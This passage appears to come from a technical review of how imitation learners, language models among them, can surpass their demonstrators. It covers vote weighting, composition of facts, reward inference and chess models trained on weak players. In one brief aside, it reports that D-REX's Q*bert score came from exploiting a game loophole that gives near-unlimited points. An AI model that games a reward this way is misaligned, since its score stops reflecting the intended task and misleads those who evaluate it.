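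$$\hat w_i = \ln\frac{k_i + 1}{m_i - k_i + 1}$$

A demonstrator who is right five times out of five now gets a weight of $\ln 6 \approx 1.79$, about the same as one whose accuracy is known to be 86%. Without a prior, no single rule is best for every possible set of accuracies.

In their simulations, five voters had accuracies drawn at random from 0 to 1. The obvious estimate needed about 60 test questions per voter to outperform a cruder rule that weights each voter by $k_i/m_i - \tfrac12$. The rule with the prior beat both at every sample size. Pulling the weights towards zero is therefore safer when the track record is short.

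### What anonymity costs

An imitator trained on unlabelled answers can learn only how many demonstrators gave each answer. Suppose three demonstrators have accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, and the best one says "yes" while the other two say "no". Someone who knows which demonstrator gave which answer should answer "yes", with odds of $9/(1.5 \times 1.5) = 4$ to 1. The unlabelled answers show only a two-to-one majority for "no", and they would look the same if one of the weaker demonstrators had been the only one to say "yes".

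When the three demonstrators split two to one, the majority is right 71% of the time. Following the majority is therefore the best strategy if you don't know who gave each answer, and it scores 0.79 overall. Knowing who gave each answer would raise the score to 0.9. Lowering the temperature or adding more data can't close this gap, because the mixture doesn't show which demonstrator gave which answer.

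One remedy is to change how much each demonstrator contributes. If every demonstrator is better than chance and each one's share of the answers is proportional to their optimal weight, an imitator at temperature 0 gives the optimal vote. In the example, the best demonstrator only needs to supply more than half of the data.

Another option is to include each demonstrator's name in the input during training. The imitator can then learn their answers separately, and a user can ask for the best demonstrator's answer or take a weighted vote. The user still has to determine which demonstrators are reliable. In ordinary text, writing style and vocabulary can partly identify the author, so a language model may be less limited than a model trained only on bare answers.

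### Inferring skill from agreement

It is possible to estimate skill without knowing any right answers. Suppose the demonstrators err independently on yes-or-no questions, and let $a_i = 2p_i - 1$, which is 0 for a guesser and 1 for someone who is always right. Two demonstrators agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

$$p_i p_j + (1-p_i)(1-p_j) = \frac{1 + a_i a_j}{2}$$

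Doubling the rate and subtracting 1 gives $c_{ij} = a_i a_j$. With three demonstrators who are all better than chance,

$$a_1 = \sqrt{\frac{c_{12}\,c_{13}}{c_{23}}}$$

If three demonstrators have accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, the best one agrees with each of the others on 58% of questions, and the other two agree with each other on 52%. This gives $c_{12} = c_{13} = 0.16$ and $c_{23} = 0.04$, so $a_1 = 0.8$ and $p_1 = 0.9$, which matches the best demonstrator's actual accuracy.

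Agreement rates can't distinguish a group of good demonstrators from a group of bad ones, because replacing every accuracy $p$ with $1-p$ leaves the rates unchanged. One therefore has to assume that most of the group is better than chance or check at least one answer. Shared errors are a worse problem. If the two weaker demonstrators copied each other, $c_{23}$ would be 1, and the formula would give them accuracies of 100% and the best demonstrator only 58%.

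*Towards Group Learning* (2022) models a simpler approach, in which judges estimate each expert's accuracy from how often they expect to agree with that expert, then apply the optimal weights to these estimates. A judge who is right 70% of the time agrees with a 90%-accurate expert on 66% of questions and with a 60%-accurate expert on 54%. Treating these agreement rates as accuracies would rank the experts correctly but greatly underestimate the better one's accuracy.

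### Learned skill in 2026 models

Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, train a language model and estimate its annotators' skill at the same time. They assume that annotator $i$ gives the label the model would predict with probability $\beta_i$ and otherwise guesses evenly among $K$ options:

$$P(y \mid x, i) = \beta_i\, P_\theta(y \mid x) + \frac{1-\beta_i}{K}$$

Training adjusts both the model $P_\theta$ and the values of $\beta_i$ to fit the labels. Labels from an annotator with a low $\beta_i$ then have little effect on the model.

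The researchers tested this on real labels from crowds of very uneven quality. The method did best in all 12 comparisons, beating the strongest alternative by an average of 2.9 percentage points. In spotting personal attacks in Wikipedia comments, a 250-million-parameter model reached 93.5% with the method, compared with 84.9% when trained on majority votes. On a fourth dataset, where trained raters were about equally good, the method made almost no difference.

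These gains are larger than an ordinary crowd would give, because the researchers built each training set from the annotators who agreed most and least with the correct labels. The results don't show a model beating its best demonstrator. In rating comments as toxic, neutral or healthy, the best annotator agreed with the correct labels 94% of the time, while the best model reached 73.8%. The models also fell short of the top annotator on the other two uneven datasets, although the top score among hundreds or thousands of people partly reflects luck.

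In simulations with known accuracies, the learned skills put the annotators in the right order. Ghiasvand and colleagues interpret $\beta_i$ as the probability of a correct label, but in their formula a random guess can also be right. If the model's own predictions are perfect, an annotator's accuracy is $\beta_i + (1-\beta_i)/K$. The table compares the values this implies with those the method learned, for annotators with accuracies of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1:

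| Question set | Options | Implied values | Learned values |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 4 | 0.87, 0.33, 0 | 0.82, 0.33, 0.02 |
| RiddleSense | 5 | 0.88, 0.38, 0 | 0.89, 0.39, 0.02 |
| ARC | 4 | 0.87, 0.33, 0 | 0.95, 0.71, 0.21 |
| PubMedQA | 3 | 0.85, 0.25, 0 | 0.99, 0.82, 0.00 |
| PIQA | 2 | 0.80, 0, 0 | 0.30, 0.01, 0.00 |

The method recovered the right values almost exactly on the first two sets. It overrated the middle annotator on ARC and PubMedQA, and badly underrated the best one on the two-option set.

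In one test on the two-option set, one annotator was right 90% of the time and two were right 10% of the time, so only 37% of the labels were correct. The largest model scored 26% after ordinary training and 76% with the new method, close to the 78% it reached with correct labels. The labels can't explain this success, because they would fit at least as well if two annotators were right 90% of the time and one was right 10% of the time. The model's earlier training probably steered it to the correct interpretation.

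Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) address the same ambiguity in *Imitating the Imperfect*. They assume that every demonstrator mixes the same good way of acting with the same bad one, in different proportions. A classifier learns to predict which demonstrator produced each action, and actions typical of the more skilled demonstrators get higher scores. Swapping "good" and "bad" would fit the data equally well, so the method needs an expert to judge at least one action. It then trains a policy by trial and error with the scores as the reward, so it goes beyond pure imitation. In simulated control tasks, it performed about as well as methods trained only on the good demonstrations, even when the demonstrators acted well just 5% to 15% of the time.

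### Choosing a demonstrator for each part of an answer

A single weight per demonstrator is too crude when each one is good at a different part of the task. *From Global to Factor-Wise Expert Composition in Discrete Diffusion Models* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) combines models that fill in the coloured grids of ARC-AGI, a set of visual reasoning puzzles. One model had learned where objects go but not their colours, while another had learned only the colours. Giving the first model more weight helps put objects in the right places but also adds its arbitrary colours.

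For each cell of the grid, the method uses the model with the largest gap between the probabilities of its two most probable colours. It consistently outperformed methods that give each model one weight for the whole grid. It can produce a grid that neither model would have produced alone, which is a form of composition.

This choice uses no rewards, but it works only if more confident predictions are more likely to be right. It would favour a model that gives a wrong colour a probability of 0.95 over one that gives the right colour 0.7.

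### Following whoever has the best prospects

In a task with many steps, the best demonstrator to follow may change. *Policy Improvement via Imitation of Multiple Oracles* (Cheng, Kolobov and Agarwal, 2020) gives an example with two demonstrators, one who always goes left and one who always goes right. Each earns a reward of 1/2. Switching between them once earns 3/4, and switching twice earns 1.

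Let $V^k(s)$ be the total reward we expect from state $s$ onwards if demonstrator $k$ takes over and finishes the task. A natural rule is to follow the demonstrator with the highest $V^k(s)$ for one action, then choose again at the next state.

Cheng and colleagues prove that this rule is never worse than any of the demonstrators. This can be shown by working backwards from the end of the task. Suppose the rule does at least as well as every demonstrator from the next state on. In the current state $s$, it copies the action of the demonstrator $k$ with the highest value $V^k(s)$, so it earns the same immediate reward as $k$ and then does at least as well as $k$ would. Its total is therefore at least $V^k(s)$.

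The rule can still miss large gains. Suppose a task has two stages, both of which must succeed:

| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Whole task |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| Best prospects | follows A | follows B | 0.81 |

If B's success rate at stage 1 improves from 0.40 to 0.52, its chance of completing the whole task rises to 0.468, which is higher than A's. The rule then follows B throughout, so B's improvement lowers the rule's score from 0.81 to 0.468. This happens because $V^k$ is calculated as if demonstrator $k$ will finish the task, while the rule can switch demonstrators.

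Another rule is to look one step ahead and assume that the best demonstrator for the next state will take over. In the example, this gives starting with A a value of $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$, so the rule makes the right choice. It is also never worse than any demonstrator, but Cheng and colleagues construct some cases where it beats the other rule and some where it loses.

Both rules need estimates of future reward. Recorded actions don't show how well each action turned out, so an imitator with no reward signal can't tell which demonstrator would earn more from a given state. Cheng and colleagues' algorithm lets the learner act for a while, then has a randomly chosen demonstrator finish the task, and uses the resulting rewards to estimate each $V^k$. In their simulated control tasks, adding strictly weaker demonstrators improved learning, though less so in the more complex tasks. With a fixed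 amount of practice, adding demonstrators also makes the estimate of each one's value less accurate.

Hussing, Kearns and colleagues (2024) show in *Oracle-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Max Value Ensembles* that it is enough to estimate the demonstrators' values one step at a time, on the states the combined policy reaches. On simulated robot-arm tasks, the resulting policy always did at least as well as the best demonstrator and sometimes much better. They also point out that the choice between tied demonstrators matters. For example, if A and B had equal prospects at the start of the two-stage task, choosing A could lead to a much higher score than choosing B.

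### The teacher envelope

In *Beyond the Best Teacher*, Lu, Chen and Tang (2026) compare a student with each of its four teachers and with a ceiling built from all of them. They trained the teachers from the same small language model using reinforcement learning. Each new teacher practised on problems that none of the earlier ones solved more than half the time. The student, a model of the same size, then learned from all four. The ceiling, or "teacher envelope", is the highest score any teacher achieved on each test.

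| | Mathematics, average of seven tests | Programming | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher 1 | 15.47 | 19.23 | 26.67 |
| Teacher 2 | 16.37 | 17.55 | 24.17 |
| Teacher 3 | 16.01 | 18.50 | 25.21 |
| Teacher 4 | 15.80 | 16.11 | 24.92 |
| Teacher envelope | 17.74 | 19.23 | 26.67 |
| Student | 16.70 | 20.83 | 28.50 |

The student beat every teacher in all three areas. In mathematics, its lead over the best teacher was only a third of a point, about 24% of the gap between that teacher and the envelope. It tied the envelope on one of the seven mathematics tests and fell below it on the other six. Each of the other two areas has only one test, so the envelope is the best teacher's score and beating it is less of an achievement.

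Choosing the best teacher for each problem gives a much higher ceiling. Averaged over three families of mathematics competitions, this choice scores 31.3, compared with 24.6 for the student and 24.3 for the best single teacher. Some of that gap is luck, because the researchers gave each teacher eight attempts at a problem and used the same attempts to pick the winner and to score it. If four identical teachers each had a 50% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, the luckiest would solve it in 68% of its attempts on average. As with the human crowds, choosing the winner on one set of attempts and scoring it on another would remove this luck.

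The weighting of the teachers also affected the student's score. With equal weights, the student scored 15.81 in mathematics, slightly below the teachers' average of 15.91. Weighting each teacher by its success on each training problem raised the score to 15.99, still below the best teacher. The student beat that teacher only when the researchers added a term that preserved token choices specific to whichever teacher was best on a given problem.

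The method depends on automatic correctness checks to train and weight the teachers. The experiment therefore shows that a student can beat its best teacher when given information about which teachers are reliable on each problem, but it provides little evidence about imitators that must infer this themselves.

### Is the wisdom of the crowd a ceiling?

The forum post *Language models can generate superior text compared to their input* argues that a language model's ceiling is the wisdom of the crowd, not the ability of any individual. Its example is Francis Galton's report on a 1906 contest to guess the weight of an ox. The median of 787 guesses was 1,207 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198.

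The crowd's answer here is a median, which is close to Cunningham's medium benchmark. A language model at temperature 0 gives the most common answer instead. If five people guess 1,100, 1,100, 1,190, 1,210 and 1,250 pounds, the median is 1,190 but the most common guess is 1,100. You can still get the median from an imitator that has learned the whole distribution, for example by sampling many guesses and taking the middle one.

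The post treats any departure from the most likely next word as noise. Commenters objected that some departures are creative, and that shared bias could cause most of people's errors. If a rare answer is better than the common one, or if the demonstrators are all biased in the same direction, the crowd can do worse than its best member. An imitator can then reach this ceiling without beating the best demonstrator.

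The claim applies best when the demonstrators have all answered the same questions equally often, the imitator can't tell them apart, and it copies them accurately. The imitator's score at temperature 0 is then exactly that of the demonstrators' plurality vote.

When people mostly answer what they know, an imitator can do much better than an equal vote. The two specialists, for example, each supplied 90% of the answers in the half they got right. They always disagree on yes-or-no questions, so an equal vote between them scores only 0.5, while their imitator scored 0.9 even under plain sampling. Knowing each demonstrator's skill can raise the ceiling further, because the votes can then be weighted optimally.

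The crowd that sets the ceiling can also change during training. Companies often train language models further on answers written by paid raters, and Cunningham argues that this gives more weight to people who are mostly not experts. Such a model may follow instructions better but lose some of the specialist knowledge it learned from earlier data.

The claim also assumes that the demonstrators faced the same problem as the imitator. One commenter imagines a web page that lists scrambled codes, each followed by the text that produced it. The page's author started with the text and could easily scramble it. The imitator sees the code first and must reverse the scrambling to predict the text, which may be far beyond anyone who contributed to the data. A perfect predictor would need this ability, but training may not be able to produce it.

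On some tasks, the crowd sets the ceiling by definition. Cunningham gives the example of content moderation, where the correct label is often whatever most paid raters chose. The majority then scores 100% however poor its judgement, and no model can beat it. A model can still outscore each individual rater by matching the majority more often than they do, but the score measures agreement with the majority rather than the quality of moderation.

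## How a learner can go beyond every demonstrator's answer

If an input appears in the training data, a perfect imitator at any temperature can give only answers that some demonstrator gives to it. Voting and selection can therefore produce the right answer only if at least one demonstrator sometimes gives it.

On new inputs, the imitator's answers depend on how it generalises. Abreu and colleagues use the term "skill generalization" for success on test inputs that never occur in training. One way to achieve it is composition, in which the learner combines pieces of knowledge that no single demonstrator has all of.

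### Two people and three weights

Cunningham shows how this can work in the weighted-sum model from earlier, again with true weights of 2, 4 and 6. Each person has observed the answers to two questions and has to guess the rest:

| Question | True answer | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,1,1)$ | 12 | 12 (observed) | 12 (observed) |
| $(1,-1,1)$ | 4 | 4 (observed) | 6 |
| $(1,1,-1)$ | 0 | 4 | 0 (observed) |
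| $(1,-1,-1)$ | −8 | −4 | −6 |

The first person's two questions differ only in the second feature, and their answers differ by 8, so this person can work out that the second weight is 4. In the same way, the second person can work out that the third weight is 6. Each person knows only the sum of the other two weights, so neither can find them individually.

A computer trained on both people's observations has three equations for three unknowns:

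$$w_2 = \frac{12-4}{2} = 4, \qquad w_3 = \frac{12-0}{2} = 6, \qquad w_1 = 12 - 4 - 6 = 2$$

It therefore answers $-8$ to the last question, which is exactly right. Voting on the two guesses or averaging them could not produce this answer, because it lies outside their range. The computer needs both sets of records. Without the first person's answer to $(1,-1,1)$, it would have only the information the second person has, and would answer $-6$.

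The example assumes all questions share the same structure. Suppose the true answer were 5 higher whenever the second and third features are both $-1$. None of the recorded answers would change, so the computer would still answer $-8$, but the right answer would be $-3$. The computer would do worse than both people, whose guesses are $-4$ and $-6$.

It also assumes that people record what they observed and not what they guessed. If both people wrote down answers to every possible question, the computer's answer to the last question would be $-5$, the average of their guesses. If the first person adds just one guess, $-4$ for the last question, to the four observations, a least-squares fit to all five records gives nearly the same answer, about $-5.1$.

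Cunningham's nearest real example is GPT-3, which answered questions in Catalan fairly well although only 0.02% of its training text was in Catalan. It could presumably combine facts from text in other languages with Catalan learned from Catalan speakers to answer questions that no Catalan speaker could. This is suggestive, but it isn't conclusive because we don't know what each demonstrator knew.

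### When combining facts is simpler than memorising

Abreu and colleagues study composition with two-hop questions, which join two facts through an entity that the question doesn't name. For example, answering which award a film's screenwriter received requires knowing who wrote the film and which award that person won. One demonstrator may know who wrote the film, and another may know which award the writer won.

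In their theoretical model, the training set $D$ contains distinct two-hop questions with correct answers. For each of these questions, some demonstrator knows both facts. A learner can fit the data in two ways:

- It can memorise the answer to every question, which takes $|D|$ entries in a table.
- It can store single facts and look up two in a row. If $F$ is the set of all single facts, this takes at most $|F|$ entries, plus a fixed cost $\kappa$ for feeding the result of one look-up into the next.

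Both fit the training data perfectly, so cross-entropy does not favour either. Abreu and colleagues therefore assume a simplicity bias, meaning that the learner picks the least complex function that fits. It then prefers to combine facts whenever

$$|D| > |F| + \kappa$$

With 1,000 single facts and a fixed overhead equal to 200 entries, 1,201 training questions would be enough to make storing and combining facts more compact than memorising every answer. The memorised table has no entry for a new question, but the learner that combines facts can still answer it if it has stored both facts the question requires.

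The demonstrators must know enough connected facts to supply these examples. An entity with $d_{\text{in}}$ facts leading to it and $d_{\text{out}}$ facts leading away from it joins $d_{\text{in}} \times d_{\text{out}}$ pairs, but a demonstrator can supply only the pairs in which they know both facts. Suppose every entity has ten facts in each direction, and $k$ demonstrators divide them equally. There are then 10 single facts per entity, and the number of two-hop examples per entity is

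$$k \times \frac{10}{k} \times \frac{10}{k} = \frac{100}{k}$$

With five demonstrators there are 20 examples per entity, so combining facts is simpler if the fixed overhead is small. With ten demonstrators there are only 10 examples per entity, and the condition fails. Adding demonstrators helps a vote by spreading their errors across different answers, but dividing the same knowledge among more specialists makes combining facts harder to learn.

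### The two-hop experiment

To test this, Abreu and colleagues used the fictional knowledge graph from their selection experiment. Each demonstrator knew one cluster of facts and wrote nothing false. The imitator was a one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model. It was trained on 6 million paragraphs of single facts and up to 80,000 two-hop facts, each within a single demonstrator's knowledge. The test used about 65,000 two-hop questions that joined facts from different clusters, so no demonstrator knew both facts needed for any question.

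| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guessing the most common entity of the right type | 20% |
| Training on all 80,000 two-hop facts | 34% |
| The same, with varied phrasing | 37% |
| Writing out the intermediate step | Over 60% |

The graph has about 54,500 single facts, so 80,000 examples satisfy the condition if the fixed overhead is below about 25,500 entries. The model also knew the single facts almost perfectly, so with the assumed simplicity bias it should have answered nearly every question correctly. If it instead combined facts on some questions and guessed on the rest with 20% accuracy, an overall accuracy of 34% would mean that it combined facts on only about one question in six.

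The condition also predicts a sudden change in accuracy once there are enough examples, but accuracy rose steadily with more examples. The theory therefore explains why examples of composition help, but it doesn't predict how well a real network will do. In preliminary tests, larger models brought little improvement.

The researchers wrote each paragraph in four ways, from a fixed template to a more creative version written by a language model. Rephrasing the single facts helped, but rephrasing the two-hop facts made no difference.

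Writing out the intermediate step helped much more. The model named the screenwriter before the award, and the researchers graded only the award. This turns composition into selection, because some demonstrator has answered each step of the question, even though the two-hop question is new. The model first outputs the screenwriter's name, as someone who knows about films would. That name is then part of its input, so it can name the award as someone who knows about that person would. Without the written step, the model has to find the name internally and use it in a second look-up before it produces any output.

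If both look-ups worked as well as they did for single facts, accuracy would be close to 100%. One possible reason for the gap is that the model learned the facts as statements in paragraphs but had to recall them as answers to questions.

### When demonstrators reason differently

People who agree on an answer may reach it by different steps, which can make their written reasoning much harder to learn from. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (Joshi, Magen and colleagues, 2026) studies demonstrators who always reach the right answer but by different steps. The learner can't beat these demonstrators, so the question is whether it can match them.

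Joshi and colleagues use tasks in their proofs that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, would take an impractical amount of computation to learn from final answers alone. Seeing a single demonstrator's intermediate steps makes these tasks easy to learn, because the steps break a hard calculation into simple ones. They prove that a mixture of demonstrators can remove this advantage in two situations.

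The task can be hard when different people answer different questions, even if there are only two demonstrators and the learner knows who wrote each solution. In the proof, demonstrator A's working is uninformative when the answer is 0, and demonstrator B's is uninformative when the answer is 1. If A answers exactly the questions whose answer is 0 and B answers the rest, the training data contains no useful working.

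The learner can still imitate each demonstrator separately and produce two solutions to a new question, one of which will usually match what the right demonstrator would have written. But it can't tell which one, because that requires working out from the question who would answer it, and no efficient learner can do that here. If it were easy to learn who answers which questions, the learner could choose the right solution.

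In the other situation, each demonstrator is equally likely to answer any question, but the solutions aren't labelled by demonstrator. A learner that could learn the task from a modest number of one person's solutions may fail to learn it from a far larger mixture. The proof requires a slowly growing number of demonstrators, though Joshi and colleagues conjecture that two are enough.

These are worst-case results, and ordinary collections of solutions may be much easier to learn from. But the conditions do occur in practice. MathInstruct, a training set for mathematical reasoning, combines 13 collections of solutions, some in prose and some as computer programs. Similar questions can have solutions in different styles, so the question alone often isn't enough to predict the style.

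Joshi and colleagues also give a working method, in which the learner starts with many questions and their final answers. In each round it chooses a small batch of questions and gets written solutions for all of it from one demonstrator. The demonstrator may be different in each round. The learner fits a model to each batch, then combines the models using boosting, a technique that gives more weight to questions the earlier models got wrong. Reducing the target error from 1% to 0.01% takes roughly 100 times as many final answers, but the limit on written solutions per round stays the same.

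### Learning from records of nature

A record can contain patterns that its author never noticed. *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a book about AI risk, gives the example of the astronomer Tycho Brahe. In the late 1500s, Brahe carefully recorded the positions of the planets, but he never found the laws behind their motion. Johannes Kepler later used those records to discover that planets move in ellipses.

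An AI that has read only texts written up to 1601 might be trained to predict each entry in Brahe's journal. The training would reinforce anything in the model that helped it predict where Mars would appear, including knowledge that Brahe lacked. On this argument, predicting people is enough, in principle, to surpass them. *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* similarly asks whether predicting internet text is only as hard as being the smartest person who wrote any of it.

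As with the web page of scrambled codes, the model faces a harder problem than Brahe did, because he could look at the sky and the model has only the date and the earlier entries. It can beat Brahe at forecasting Mars, but it learned from his observations, not his forecasts. This is also why the computer in Cunningham's example could answer a question that neither person could.

The records must contain the pattern, though. Twenty years of observations can't show that a comet returns every 76 years if it appeared only once. The model also copies any consistent error in the measurements, such as one from an instrument that always reads a tenth of a degree too high.

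The user must also ask for an observation rather than an author's opinion. Cunningham compares the question "where will Venus be on June the 16th?" with the unfinished sentence "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be". In the training data, people answer the question with a forecast based on whatever theory they believe, but they complete the sentence with what they saw. A model that has found a better pattern than those people did should therefore give a more accurate position when it completes the sentence than when it answers the question.

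If no scientist in its training data knew of the pattern, the same model might imitate them and answer that there is no known pattern, even while its predicted observations followed one. A researcher would have to collect many predictions and look for the pattern in them. Cunningham offered this as a hypothetical in 2023 and knew of no clear case of a language model outperforming people in this way.

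The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* describes Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter language model trained only on older text, which could test the idea on real text. Its developers want to know whether such a model can anticipate later discoveries. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested testing whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could derive general relativity. That would be harder than predicting Brahe's journal, because the model would have to produce a theory. A model that faithfully imitated physicists writing in 1911 would give the theories they believed.

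### What a model learns from orbits

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested how much physics a model learns from predicting orbits. They simulated 10 million sequences of planetary positions, each from a different solar system, and trained a model with 109 million parameters to predict the next position. On solar systems it had not seen, its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

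They then trained the model further to predict the force of gravity on each planet. Its predictions were poor. When they searched for a formula that fit these predictions, they found a different one for each of five groups of solar systems, and three of the formulas didn't involve distance. The same search found Newton's law every time for a model that had the planets' true masses and positions.

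The model had therefore learned to predict orbits without learning a law it could use for other questions. *If Anyone Builds It* acknowledges this kind of result, and separates the question of whether current methods and data are good enough from the question of what is possible in principle.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the problem to how the model represented positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins. The model had to learn which bins were close together, and it learned this only roughly, which made distances hard to calculate. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead and added noise to the training inputs so that the model learned to cope with its own small errors.

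In a simplified version of the task with one planet, what the model learned depended on how many past positions it could see. The table shows how accurately the researchers could read two kinds of quantity from the model's internal activity, where 1 is perfect:

| Past positions visible | Shape of the ellipse | Force of gravity |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | 0.999 |

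When the model had a long history of the planet's positions, it fitted an ellipse to the path and continued it, as Kepler would have. It calculated the force instead, as Newton would have, when it had only two positions. Two are enough for this because they show where the planet is and how it is moving.

The model with the long history made more accurate predictions, so training for accuracy alone would favour Kepler's approach here. The model found the force only when researchers who already knew Newton's law restricted its input. The Brahe argument is therefore stronger as a claim about forecasting than about discovering the underlying laws. Even the forecasting result came from millions of simulated solar systems, whereas Brahe could observe only one.

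### Inferring what the demonstrators want

Another kind of learner infers from demonstrations what people are trying to achieve, then looks for a better way to achieve it. It can take actions that no demonstrator would have taken, but it needs more than copied behaviour to do so.

Cunningham points out that people can often recognise good work they could not produce. Suppose a slogan's persuasiveness is the weighted sum of three features, each either 1 or $-1$, with weights 2, $-1$ and 3. People judge every slogan they see correctly, but when writing their own they wrongly believe the second feature helps, so they write $(1,1,1)$, which scores 4. A model that has learned their judgements can check all eight combinations and find $(1,-1,1)$, which scores 6.

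Cunningham's real example is a model that learned to summarise text from people's ratings of summaries. People preferred its summaries to human-written ones 70% of the time, although the human writers may not have been aiming for what the raters wanted. The method needs both examples of finished work and ratings of such work.

*Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) shows that if a learner knows the reward function belongs to a small enough set of possibilities, it can earn as much reward as the demonstrator without matching the demonstrator's distribution of answers. Surpassing the demonstrator requires further conditions.

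### A condition for surpassing the demonstrator

Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, give a sufficient condition for a learner that estimates the reward and then optimises it. The task consists of a sequence of states, and each state $s$ has a true reward

$$R^*(s) = w^\top \phi(s) + \epsilon(s)$$

Here $\phi(s)$ is a list of features of the state, $w^\top\phi(s)$ is the learner's estimate of the reward, and $\epsilon(s)$ is the error in that estimate. The absolute values of the weights in $w$ add up to at most 1. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Its score $J$ is its expected total reward, with a reward $t$ steps ahead multiplied by $\gamma^t$ for some $\gamma$ below 1.

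Let $\pi^*$ be the best possible policy, $\hat\pi$ the learner's policy and $J(D)$ the average score of the demonstrations. The learner is guaranteed to beat that average if

$$J(\pi^*) - J(D) \;>\; \Delta + \frac{2\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

where $\delta$ is the largest error in the estimated reward of any state. To find $\Delta$, add up each feature over time for $\pi^*$ and for $\hat\pi$, with the same discounting, and take the largest difference between them.

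The proof bounds how far the learner can fall short of the best policy. The estimated part of the reward accounts for at most $\Delta$ of the difference, because the weights add up to at most 1. The error is at most $\delta$ in each state, so it can change a policy's score by at most $\delta(1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots) = \delta/(1-\gamma)$. It could raise the score of $\pi^*$ and lower that of $\hat\pi$, so it adds at most $2\delta/(1-\gamma)$ to the difference. If the demonstrations fall short of the best policy by more than $\Delta + 2\delta/(1-\gamma)$, the learner must beat them.

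Suppose the best possible score is 100, with $\gamma = 0.99$, $\delta = 0.01$ and $\Delta = 1$. The right-hand side is then $1 + 2 = 3$, so the learner is guaranteed to beat demonstrations that average 95, but not ones that average 98. The same argument works for the best demonstrator if we replace $J(D)$ with that demonstrator's score. Nobody can check the condition without knowing the true reward, but the guarantee depends on how much room for improvement the demonstrators leave and how well the learner estimates and optimises the reward.

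Estimating the reward from behaviour alone is a problem because many different rewards can explain the same actions. Brown and colleagues add the assumption that a policy gets worse as its actions become more random. Their method, D-REX, has four steps:

1. Train an imitator on the demonstrations.
2. Let it act with increasing amounts of randomness, and rank the results from least to most random.
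3. Learn a reward that gives higher scores to the less random runs.
4. Use reinforcement learning to find a policy that earns as much of this reward as possible.

They tested D-REX on two simulated robots and seven Atari video games, with demonstrations from a partly trained program. It beat the best single demonstration in eight of the nine tasks. These are the scores in four of them:

| Task | Average demonstration | Best demonstration | Imitation alone | D-REX |
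|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (robot) | 1,029 | 1,168 | 944 | 2,072 |
| Breakout | 34.5 | 59 | 29.8 | 94.7 |
| Q\*bert | 770 | 850 | 1,014 | 22,544 |
| Pong | 3.7 | 14 | 8.6 | −9.5 |

Imitation alone beat the best demonstration only in Q\*bert. D-REX's very high score in that game came from a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points, so it is weak evidence that the method found the demonstrator's aim. Brown and colleagues also reported the best of three training runs by true reward, which makes the results look somewhat better than a typical run.

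D-REX needs no human rankings or true rewards during training, but it does need an environment to practise in. It also assumes that performance falls steadily as noise increases, which Pan and colleagues point out may not hold in more complex tasks. They add that the learned reward may be unreliable in states the demonstrations never reached.

### Beating the expert by seeking novelty

In *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2025), the learner beat its demonstrator in all six Atari games tested, with an average score 5.33 times as high. The demonstrator was a program trained on the true rewards. The learner saw only a tenth of the program's play from before the program lost its first life.

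Their method, ILDE, also practises in the game without seeing its score. It rewards the learner for three things: acting like the demonstrator, reaching states unlike those it has recently visited, and finding situations that a model trained on the demonstrations predicts badly. Removing some of these rewards shows where the gain comes from:

| Rewards used | Average score relative to the demonstrator | Games in which it beat the demonstrator |
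|---|---|---|
| All three | 5.33 | 6 of 6 |
| Both novelty rewards, without imitation | 4.71 | 5 of 6 |
| Imitation only | 0.37 | 1 of 6 |

Most of the gain came from seeking novelty, and much less from working out what the demonstrator wanted. This suits many Atari games, where a player who keeps reaching new situations usually scores more points. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the task rewards novelty. Its advantage over other methods was smaller in simulated robot control. In a task that requires keeping something steady, rewarding novelty could push the learner away from what the demonstrator wanted.

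## How to test for it: chess models trained on weak players

Chess is a good way to test these conditions because players have ratings. A researcher can train an imitator only on games by players below a chosen rating and measure how well it plays. On Lichess, a free chess site that publishes its games, a player rated 200 points above an opponent should win about 75% of the time. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) gives the site's average rating as 1525, with 5% of players below 1000 and 10% above 2000.

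### The ChessFormer experiment

Zhang and colleagues trained three models, which they call ChessFormers, on Lichess games from January to October 2023. They trained the first only on games between players rated up to 1000, the second up to 1300, and the third up to 1500. Each model is a 50-million-parameter transformer, the type of network behind most language models.

The models learned to predict the next character in games written as text, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6". They received no board, rules or player ratings. A model could write an illegal move during play, but it lost the game if it failed to produce a legal one in five attempts.

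To rate the models, the researchers used Stockfish, a very strong chess program that can also play at weaker levels. They first had levels 1, 3 and 5 play several hundred games against rated bots on Lichess, which gave those levels ratings of 1552, 1842 and 2142. Each model then played 100 games against each level. They tested the models at temperatures from 0.001 to 1.5.

At the lowest temperature, the first two models reached a rating of about 1500, roughly 500 and 200 points above their caps. The third played at about the level of its demonstrators and did not beat its cap. Those two models passed their caps only at low temperatures, which fits the proof that plain sampling cannot beat the best demonstrator under fixed weights.

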